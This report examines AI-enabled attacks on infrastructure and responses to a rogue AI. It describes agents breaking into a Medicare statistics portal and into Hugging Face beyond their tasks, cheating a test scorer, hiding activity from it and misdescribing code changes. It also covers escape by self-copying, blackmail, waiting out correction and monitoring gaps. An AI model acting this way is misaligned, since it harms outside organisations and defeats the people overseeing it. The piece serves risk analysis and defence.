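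An attack that breaks a controller can be a failure or a success, depending on what the attacker wants. A spy would lose access and probably alert the owner. Someone trying to stop a pump might be satisfied, since staff would have to run it by hand until they could replace the controller. Jones (2026) noted in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that water utilities use such devices. If many controllers broke, a shortage of spares could prolong the stoppages.

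### Writing the plan

Attackers need both a way into a plant and a plan suited to it. Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, studied the planning separately. It gave ten AI models information about potential targets, such as software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach a particular objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests in the study, 2,520 were attempts to write a complete attack plan.

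Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported very different results for different models:

| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90% |
| Strongest open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Three others that Frenos placed at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The second row is worrying because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. A low success rate may not protect anyone, since an attacker can ask repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, a model that succeeds 5.2% of the time has about a 66% chance of producing at least one successful plan in 20 attempts. The attacker would then have to recognise the good plan, which takes some of the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

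The study measured only planning. A plan can look complete and still fail because the plant's drawings are out of date or an engineer has replaced a device. The models also received information that a real attacker would have to gather. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or work out why three frontier models did so much worse than the top three. Some may have refused to help, or the top three may have been newer. Like Booz Allen, Frenos sells protection against the danger it is measuring.

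However, the company's researchers used a fairly simple setup, and co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better supporting software would have helped the models. Sabin also points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. A model's mistakes are therefore less reassuring here than they would be in an attack on an office network.

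### AI in real attacks

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned of an "active threat" to programmable logic controllers made by Siemens. Unidentified attackers were looking for controllers exposed to the internet and using AI to write scripts that exploited known flaws. They disguised some of their tools as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies called this an evolution in attackers' abilities, because AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to write such scripts (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

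The agencies thought the attackers were probably carrying out reconnaissance to prepare for later disruption. They did not say who was responsible, and Greig's account of the warning doesn't mention any plant that had stopped. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers find AI useful for writing industrial attack tools, but it doesn't show that the tools work as intended. People also appear to have been directing the work. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the reconnaissance was "the first half of an effects operation", and that the second half would be cheap. The Forescout experiment gives some support to the claim about cost, although the ruined controller suggests the second half could also be unpredictable.

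Attackers went further in early July, when they used open-source AI agents to break into government bodies and energy companies. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade publication's summary of foreign news reports, describes 12 waves of attacks. The system used up to eight agents at a time, each with its own job. It broke into a government website and went on to a government email system, a nuclear safety regulator, technology suppliers and at least seven energy companies, stealing data and login details.

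If this account is right, agents can already do in real organisations much of what they do on a cyber range, including moving from one victim to the next. But the account is second-hand and leaves out details such as the country, the attackers' identity and how much people helped the agents. It mentions theft but no interruption of supply, and the agents may have reached only the energy companies' office networks.

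CBINEWS also says there was no evidence of AI in the attacks on American waterworks that summer. AI could still increase the number of people who try such simple attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that one AI model could build on another model's progress against the same target, saving time and money. RAND warns that an organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore be easier to attack again, and that it may be harder to tell who did what.

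### Putting numbers on the risk

A test score does not say how much harm to expect, since that also depends on how many people attack, how often and with what effect. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect the two. They built models of nine kinds of attack, one of which is the disruption of infrastructure by a highly capable group. Each model estimates the damage in an average year:

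expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $30 million in damage. The expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to $152 million a year, because the increases multiply.

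To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues split it into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics maintained by the non-profit MITRE. The steps include getting into a system, running a program and causing the final effect. An attack has to get through every step, so they combine the probabilities of success at each step. AI can improve the attacker's chance at each one, and researchers call this improvement uplift.

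This matters for the choice between a small electric utility and a large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacking the small utility takes four steps and the large one eight, and that the attacker has a 60% chance at each. Multiplying the chances gives these results:

| Target | Chance of success at 60% per step | Chance at 80% per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small utility, four steps | 13% | 41% | About 3 times |
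| Large utility, eight steps | 1.7% | 17% | About 10 times |

The large utility is still the harder target, but it gains less from its extra defences than it used to. Since it also has far more customers, an attacker who once settled for a small utility might now try the large one. Murray and colleagues call this target uplift and examine it for attacks on infrastructure. The steps of a real attack are not independent or equally difficult, so the table illustrates the reasoning and is not a forecast.

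For the real estimates, the researchers began with attacks in which AI played little or no part, using past cases and threat reports. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to imitate experts. They then randomly drew thousands of combinations from the ranges of estimates to calculate a range of possible damage.

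In the models, the AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage rose significantly again with systems that could reliably do every task in the two sets. None of the four factors explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. It helped most with gaining access, running programs and causing the final effect.

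Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts disagreed most about how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. Those factors depend on motives and opportunities that tests of AI models don't measure. The simulated experts usually predicted less uplift than the human ones, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. Current models are at the harder end of that range. The method is more useful for finding where experts disagree than for deciding how much a utility should spend.

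### Which limits on past attacks still hold?

On this evidence, AI agents reduce preparation time more than any other limit on attackers. Sandworm spent 19 months preparing its first attack on Ukraine's grid. Agents can now do parts of that work in hours, including searching a network, studying a control system and writing the tools. An attacker may still have to wait for a chance to get in, or for a moment when a strike would matter. The laboratory tests were also far smaller than an operation against 30 substations, so their 16 minutes can't be compared directly with Sandworm's 19 months.

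The need for expertise in industrial systems is also a weaker barrier than it was. Attacks used to require rare specialists, but John Hultquist of Google told reporters that attackers can now have an agent learn these systems for them. The Booz Allen tests, the best scores in the Frenos study and the Siemens scripts all support this. However, an agent would still have to learn each plant's particular layout and routines from the inside.

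Variety in equipment still slows an attacker, but less than before. In Poland, the attackers had to prepare different methods for different makes of device. At the prices in the Forescout experiment, adapting an attack to a hundred kinds of controller would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which a government or a successful criminal group could easily pay. The cost might be higher for devices that differ from each other more than two models from the same manufacturer do.

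AI therefore weakens the trade-off between speed, scale and control that Maschmeyer described, but unevenly. It makes it cheaper to attack faster and to attack more targets. A thousand runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would cost $168,000 in computing. But there is little sign that AI gives attackers precise control over what happens to the machinery. Sandworm's worst attack failed because the group had overlooked a detail of the equipment, and an AI agent could make the same kind of mistake. The agent might find and fix the mistake if it could practise on a copy of the equipment, but without a copy it would have to run its first real test on the victim.

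There has been little testing of whether AI helps attackers stay hidden. The evasion scores barely changed between two generations of OpenAI's models, which is mildly encouraging, but the CISA exercise suggests that some infrastructure operators would miss a human intruder, let alone a more skilled one. An attack that ends within hours may not need much secrecy, though defenders who also use AI might notice it sooner.

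None of the studies described here tested AI against the protections that keep machinery from destroying itself. Long outages depend heavily on whether attackers can get past those protections, so this gap matters more than any remaining doubt about office networks.

Manual control remains as useful as it was in Ukraine and Minnesota, because an AI agent can't stop someone from turning a valve by hand. But AI might increase the number of sites that need manual control on the same day. None of the tests measured how quickly staff could restore a service or how many sites they could handle at once.

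Fear of retaliation still restrains governments that use AI, as long as victims can work out who attacked them. That fear may be less of a restraint as cheaper tools make attacks possible for people who have less to lose or who expect someone else to be blamed. Higher test scores for AI systems do not show how often attackers would hold back, because the people directing the agents make that choice, if anyone is directing them.

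## In what ways could an AI become the attacker?

People could use AI agents to attack many services at once, a military agent could escape its owner's control, an agent could cause an outage by mistake, or an AI could attack to gain power for itself. Deliberate attacks by people require the fewest new assumptions, because people already use AI in smaller attacks. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to, which makes accidents easier to imagine. There is no comparable case of an AI trying to seize power, and an AI that tried would need much of the infrastructure it might attack.

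| Scenario | Trigger | Aim | Systems most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People direct AI agents | A war, or a crisis that could lead to one | Force a government to give way | Power, water, communications, health care and transport together |
| A military agent escapes | Early deployment, or a failed test | Whatever its owner set, with nobody able to cancel it | Electricity, fuel and water |
| An agent causes an accident | A mistake inside a utility's network | An ordinary task, such as spying or research | One utility and the services that need it |
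| An AI seeks power | A goal that people are likely to obstruct | Keep running and control more resources | Communications and government networks, perhaps sparing power |

### People directing AI agents

A government at war, or expecting one, has the clearest reason to attack many sectors at once. It might hope to slow the enemy's army or turn its public against the war. Some of the preparation may already be done, since US agencies believe Volt Typhoon entered American utilities' networks to be ready for such a crisis.

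In Axios' *The Big One*, seven former officials and security experts described the AI-enabled attacks that worry them most. Leon Panetta, a former US defense secretary, feared that adversaries would cut the power and disable the backup systems needed for a quick recovery. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack on an unprecedented scale was coming, perhaps in one year or in five, and thought Russia might be responsible. These forecasts draw on long experience but can't be checked against any record of similar attacks.

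A human commander attacking many sectors needs specialists for each kind of target and managers to coordinate them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents divided a hacking operation among themselves with no human in charge (details below). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI predicts that attackers will deliberately copy this way of working.

It is much less certain that anyone would choose to attack everything. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a big attack to hit a few targets or a single industry, because using the best hacking methods everywhere would waste them. Victims study an attack and close the flaws it used. This argument gets weaker if AI makes new methods easy to find. In June, OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in a piece of software during tests. OpenAI blocked the flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July,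 and by 9 July agents had found another unknown flaw in the same software.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, pointed out that the United States might not limit its retaliation to cyberspace. That should deter a government in peacetime, but it matters less once that government is already fighting the United States. A terrorist group might not fear retaliation, but it would still need hidden access in many sectors or a shared point of failure.

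### A military agent that escapes

A military agent could escape while developers were still testing it, or because rivalry pushed its owner to deploy it too early. Dubber and Lazar think the greatest danger comes if the agent then copies itself. Defenders could easily switch off one copy in one data centre, but they would have to find every copy if the agent had spread them across many countries. The agent could also split one model among several computers and keep spares of each part, so the remaining computers could replace any part the defenders removed.

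In 2025, the least reliable part of an AI cyberweapon was its ability to decide what to do inside an unfamiliar network. AI agents have since taken over entire simulated company networks without human help, so they have become better at this, at least in networks without alert defenders. Running the agent on computers other than its owner's now looks like the harder problem.

Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a model split across the internet would be slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent splits a model among 40 computers and that passing results from one to the next takes a twentieth of a second. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through all 40 computers, so one token would take two seconds and a million would take 23 days. Several such groups of computers could work in parallel, so the delay would matter less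 to an agent that could wait than to one trying to act faster than a security team.

Another objection is that defenders would notice such large files being moved. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection, and that an agent could install full copies only where it found idle computing power, such as a neglected cryptocurrency farm. But a thief only has to move the data once, while a working agent keeps using processors and electricity, which whoever pays the bill may notice. A few hidden copies seem plausible, but a fast worldwide campaign run from hijacked computers seems much less likely.

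Another objection is that AI agents are too fragile to work without supervision, especially against an enemy who feeds them false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that network traffic follows published formats and is therefore easier to interpret than a battlefield. They add that NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program from 2017, together caused more than $14 billion in damage even though neither could adapt. This is good evidence that simple software can spread widely, but weaker evidence that an agent could keep a power station out of action, because those programs attacked data.

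A treaty could ban such weapons, but Dubber and Lazar doubt that it would work. A government cannot easily prove what cyber weapons it has, because a weapon becomes useless once the flaw it exploits is revealed. Code also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency and other attackers soon began using them.

The most doubtful assumption is that governments would deploy an agent they couldn't recall. Nuclear powers have publicly favoured keeping AI out of launch decisions, as Dubber and Lazar note, so rivalry does not always overcome caution. A government also has to consider its own grid, since an agent designed to attack electricity and water could spread back home, as NotPetya did.

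### An outage that nobody intended

Nakasone told Axios that a government might cause an outage by accident. After breaking into systems that supply food or water, perhaps only to keep access for later, it could lose control of the AI agent it was using. A utility's own agent could also cause an outage by accident, using access that its managers had given it. In either case, one wrong command could be enough, even if the agent never copied itself or escaped to other computers.

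AI agents have already broken systems by accident. In the Forescout experiment, Claude left a controller unusable while adapting an attack to it. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic to an internal software server they were using that it stopped working, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. Neither accident affected the public, but a similar accident at a waterworks could.

An accident of this kind would probably stay small. A mistake at one waterworks affects one town, and staff may be able to run the pumps by hand. The harm would spread only if the agent repeated its mistake at many utilities or the first failure set off others.

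Governments could also make the situation worse. Most of the experts Axios interviewed thought accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. After an accidental outage, the victims would find that their pumps had failed and that a foreign state's software was on their systems. The foreign government would have to admit that it had broken in before it could explain that the outage was a mistake, and it might not be believed.

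### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending and tried to get unpublished data from an Australian health statistics agency. When that failed, it broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

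OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an Australian government inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. In November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported.

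A larger breach, in July, affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate the models from the internet. The set included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. Many agents that got stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages on a shared server.

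Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and some took charge and assigned work to others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They had already worked out a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, submitting the answers would have earned them a perfect score.

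Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. They obtained login details, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alarm about the agents' earlier activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue.

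OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach the day after discovering that it was involved. OpenAI (2026) says it accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls on its computers. It disabled the test, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model. It also let outside researchers examine about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts.

Experts disagreed about whether the agents had "gone rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agents had been asked to do something and had cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but he did not mean that the agents had developed malicious goals.

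Both breaches are strong evidence that an agent with a harmless task can break into a stranger's computers. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical, but they joined because they expected it to help the group, so misunderstanding does not fully explain what they did. A rule against hacking may therefore not be enough if an agent is persistent and its task seems impossible.

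The evidence of hostile aims is much weaker. The agents did try to hide things, but almost always from the automated scorer rather than from people. In a shorter post about the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) gives a typical example of the worst deception of humans: an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description. None of the evidence suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face or Australian patients, and neither breach affected pumps or power lines.

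Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### An AI that seeks power for itself

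The idea of an AI seizing power is older than today's AI agents. As Dubber and Lazar summarise, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that a superintelligent AI would pursue its own goals regardless of human welfare unless its designers had given it human values. Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that people could not contain such a system once it existed. The AI would not have to hate anyone to seek power, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more computers and money, and harder to reach if the AI is switched off.

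An attack on infrastructure would need several things to go wrong:

1. The AI has a goal that reaches well beyond its current task and conflicts with what people want.
2. It expects people to stop or retrain it if they find out.
3. It can break into the right systems and stay hidden.
4. It predicts that attacking will serve its goal better than cooperating or waiting.

The 2026 breaches are mostly evidence about the third condition. The agents broke into well-run systems, but they also set off alarms. Their attempts to deceive the scorer are a mild example of the second condition. Their goals were narrow, and most of the agents would have stopped once they had passed a test. Dubber and Lazar complain that accounts of AI takeover rarely explain how a misaligned system would turn its goal into large-scale damage. For infrastructure, that explanation is hardest to give for the fourth condition.

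### Why destroying the grid would hurt the AI

An AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity and cooling. In a blackout, data centres would compete with hospitals and waterworks for diesel to run their generators, so an AI that blacked out a whole country could lose its own power within days.

The chips themselves would last much longer. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years. But data centres need people to replace fans, cables and power supplies. New chips need factories with very stable electricity, extremely pure water, and machines and chemicals from several countries. An AI would need to keep much of the world economy running to maintain its computers indefinitely, and people currently do most of that work.

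This is a strong reason to doubt that a capable AI with long-term goals would set out to destroy everything at once. It applies much less to the other scenarios. A general who orders a cyberattack has no reason to care what happens to the agents, and a runaway weapon might keep attacking the grid because its developers trained it to.

The argument also assumes that the AI tries to keep itself running and can predict how its actions will affect its own supplies. OpenAI's agents did not always do either. They crashed a server they depended on, and some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs in order to gain information for the others. One hesitated because it had plenty of its computing budget left, until other agents persuaded it. A group of agents might accept the loss of many members, although it would still need some working computers.

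### Could an AI get around this problem?

An AI could blackmail a government by threatening to shut down infrastructure while leaving it running. Criminals already profit from similar threats, and the owner of the Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom. The AI would probably have to cause a small outage first to show that it was serious, which would reveal its existence and give utilities a reason to search for its hidden access. A government might not believe a threat to black out the whole country, because the AI would lose its own electricity too. The government would also have little reason to trust the AI to stop after getting what it wanted. Blackmail could still work if the demand were modest, such as leaving one data centre switched on, and nobody could find the AI's access in time.

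A more selective attack might leave the power on and disable payments or telephones. The AI would need to understand how services depend on each other better than their operators do. A miscalculation could black out the whole grid, as a modest loss of generation did in Spain. Without telephones, engineers would struggle to repair power lines, and drivers to find the data centre that needed diesel. A data centre with its own power station would be safer from these effects, but it would still need fuel and staff. The choice of targets might also expose the AI, since investigators would wonder why an attacker had spared certain data centres.

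An AI could try to keep governments busy with each other instead of fighting them directly, perhaps by making an attack look like the work of a hostile state. Attribution is slow even when people are responsible, and analysts still disagree about who attacked Polish power plants in December 2025. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios he worried about AI both carrying out attacks and detecting them, while leaders rely on its reports when deciding whether to retaliate.

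To benefit, the AI would need governments to believe false evidence and not share what they knew with each other. It would also have to keep their quarrel from becoming a war that destroyed power stations and chip factories. An AI could start an international crisis more easily than it could manage one. Human hackers have often failed to control the effects of much simpler operations, and nobody has shown that an AI could steer such a crisis.

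The last possibility is to wait until machines can run the power stations, make the chips and do the repairs. An AI that waited would have to keep the same goal for years while its developers retrained it, and avoid detection throughout. Suppose people replace or correct the AI with probability r each year, and an attack after n years would succeed with probability L. Its overall chance of success is then:

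(1 − r)ⁿ × L

An AI planning an attack would do better to wait only if its overall chance of success later, including the risk that it loses the opportunity in the meantime, is higher than its chance of success today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would have a 5% chance of success today and a 60% chance in five years if the AI could still attempt it. If the AI has a 20% chance each year of losing the opportunity, waiting gives it about a 20% chance of success overall, so it should wait. If that yearly risk is 50%, waiting gives it only about a 2% chance, and it would do better to act at once.

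Developers now replace their leading models every few months, which suggests that r is high. Frequent replacement makes a patient plot harder, but it could also push an AI to make a desperate attempt early. An AI that expected its successors to share its goal might not mind being replaced. An AI that did act early would probably gain more from copying itself to other computers than from cutting off their electricity.

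### Is a takeover the wrong thing to worry about?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think takeover scenarios misunderstand how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish what an AI can do from how much power it has to change the world. Companies adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and an AI would first have to prove itself on less important jobs, where people could discover bad behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar precautions, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

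The Hugging Face breach gives them some support. Many of the causes were ordinary: agents shared login details, isolated computers had an indirect route to the internet, and staff let a test continue after an alarm. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Hugging Face's own security team and AI tools stopped the attack.

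But the agents also gained access that nobody had decided to give them. A power company that adopts AI slowly can still have someone else's agent in its network. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more reassuring about AI that companies install in control rooms than about AI that breaks in. The argument also depends on what people will probably do, and rivalry between companies or armies could make them less patient than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

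Other researchers expect people to lose control without any attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Dubber and Lazar describe, Kulveit and colleagues argued that steady improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. As AI does more of the work, institutions could depend less on people and give less weight to what they want, even without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability.

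This is close to what an AI would need if it were waiting for machines to maintain its supplies. By the time machines could run the grid and build their own replacements, people might have handed over so much control that a cyberattack would add little to it. The AI would no longer need human repair crews, so its dependence on people would no longer protect them.

Gradual erosion is also uncertain, because it would take years and much of it would be visible, giving voters and governments many chances to change course. Kulveit and colleagues worry that voters and governments would not take those chances, because each step would save money and any company or country that refused would fall behind its rivals. For example, a water company that replaced its last manual operators with AI would lose the ability to run its pumps without it, even if its security team found no intruder in the network.

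## How would a government respond, and could it shut the attacker down?

A government could probably stop an AI attacker that was still running in one known data centre, if the companies involved cooperated. Its chances would be much worse once the AI had copied itself around the world, because every known way of stopping it everywhere is either unproven or enormously destructive. Officials in crisis exercises also found that they couldn't choose a response until they knew who or what was attacking.

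### An attack on Los Angeles

In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND began a series of four crisis exercises called Robot Insurgency, which used the same scenario with different players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. For two hours, the players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, while a facilitator played the national security adviser.

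The 50 participants were 7 current or former senior officials, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a good deal from run to run. Only one of the twelve players in the third run had worked in government, while everyone in the fourth had.

The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, a cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. Reports of similar attacks came in from around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

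The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computers worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

### Why everything depended on the culprit

In the first turn, every group debated who was to blame, because each suspect called for a different response:

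| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to prevent further action, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| An uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Vital partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help in searching the world's networks for an AI. A wrong guess about who was attacking could be disastrous. If Washington blamed China for an AI's attack, it might start a war with the country whose help it most needed. If it blamed an AI for a Chinese attack, it might share details of its damaged networks with the attacker.

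The players also worried about further attacks. Smith and colleagues report that this uncertainty pushed the players towards more aggressive and disruptive measures, so they felt pressure to act before they had identified the attacker.

The organisers identified the attacker after a week, but real investigators might need much longer. Formal attribution of the December 2025 attacks on Polish power plants took more than six months. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it, but OpenAI had records of what those agents had done. An AI running on stolen computers might have no owner who could check what it had done.

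### Measures that fit any attacker, and plans nobody had

The players looked for steps they wouldn't regret whoever was to blame, and settled on three:

- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered
- planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

These steps are a sensible use of the first hours, but they can also do harm, because a suspected data centre may also be running a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

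The players most wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting down only those. They didn't know which machines were in use across the country or which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, since it would need help from the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them abroad.

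In the second turn, players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing an uncontrolled AI. Some pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telephone and internet services, so the government would need another way to communicate. Players in every run wanted to strike back at the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics.

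Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

A game like this is useful for showing which questions officials would ask and which tools they would want but lack. All four groups got stuck on attribution, which is reasonable evidence that a real meeting would too. But the game doesn't show how likely such an attack is or whether the favoured measures would work. It also didn't test whether anyone could have identified the attacker, because RAND designed the scenario to explore loss of control and the players learned who the attacker was from a briefing. Two thirds of the players were analysts, and a group of Chinese or European officials might have had different suspicions.

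### Who would give the orders?

According to *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA would coordinate the civilian side of the American response. It would work through the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, an informal forum that brings agencies together in a national cyber emergency. But CISA has no clear authority to direct other parts of the government. The president can command all of them, so this gap matters most for the many decisions that are too small or too urgent for the White House.

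Private companies own and operate most American infrastructure, and they don't have to cooperate with the government unless a regulation, contract or emergency power requires it. A water company could therefore decline a request to disconnect its controllers, perhaps because it had too few staff to run its pumps by hand.

An attack on many sectors would probably damage the networks that agencies use to talk to each other. CSIS therefore recommends an operations centre where CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and state and local governments could work face to face. It also wants CISA or another lead agency to have more authority, because it judges that the government's poor handling of smaller cyberattacks shows a need for better central leadership.

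Putting everyone in one room is a cheap and sensible precaution, but their decisions would still have to reach the country's power plants. The United States has more than 7,000 of them, and some might have lost their voice systems, as happened in Spain's blackout.

### Switching off one data centre

"There's no single plug to pull" on a powerful AI system, as Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, puts it, because such systems run across many computers. Even so, an AI that is confined to one known building should be much easier to stop than one that has spread. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, set out six steps that Americans could try, from the most precise to the crudest:

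| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Cut its network access and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
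| Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable |
| Make internet companies disconnect it | Network carriers and exchanges | They miss one connection, or the law is unclear |
| Cut off its electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

AI companies control most of the early steps, and some have improved them. Scribner reports that under rules OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach, staff must pause the activity that triggered an alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Monitoring can still miss a lot. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, 20 attacks went undetected in every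 run and only 8 were detected in every run.

Some American lawmakers want a legal "kill switch" for AI. DW reports that under the version Representative Ted Lieu supports, companies would disable or slow down the technical processes an agent relies on, rather than use a physical switch. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

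Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's power at short notice. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, and the article notes that getting one could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere.

Cutting the power might not work. In two recent incidents, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own generators, which would also keep an uncontrolled AI running. Governments have come to rely on these generators during power shortages. In October 2026, a US emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to use their backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

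In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a moderately dangerous AI, and give a hypothetical example. A medium-sized company licenses a model, adapts it for hacking, and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself. It also sends its owner false logs, so the owner sees nothing wrong. The original developer can't control the adapted agent or turn it off.

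Officials could at least find the building that houses that agent. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a copy could run undetected in many more places. Cutting the power at one address achieves little if an agent can move before officials can issue an order, as some apparently can.

### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, considers the most extreme case, an AI that is spreading around the world and threatens human life on a huge scale. It covers three methods that might work globally and that the United States could conceivably use alone and at short notice.

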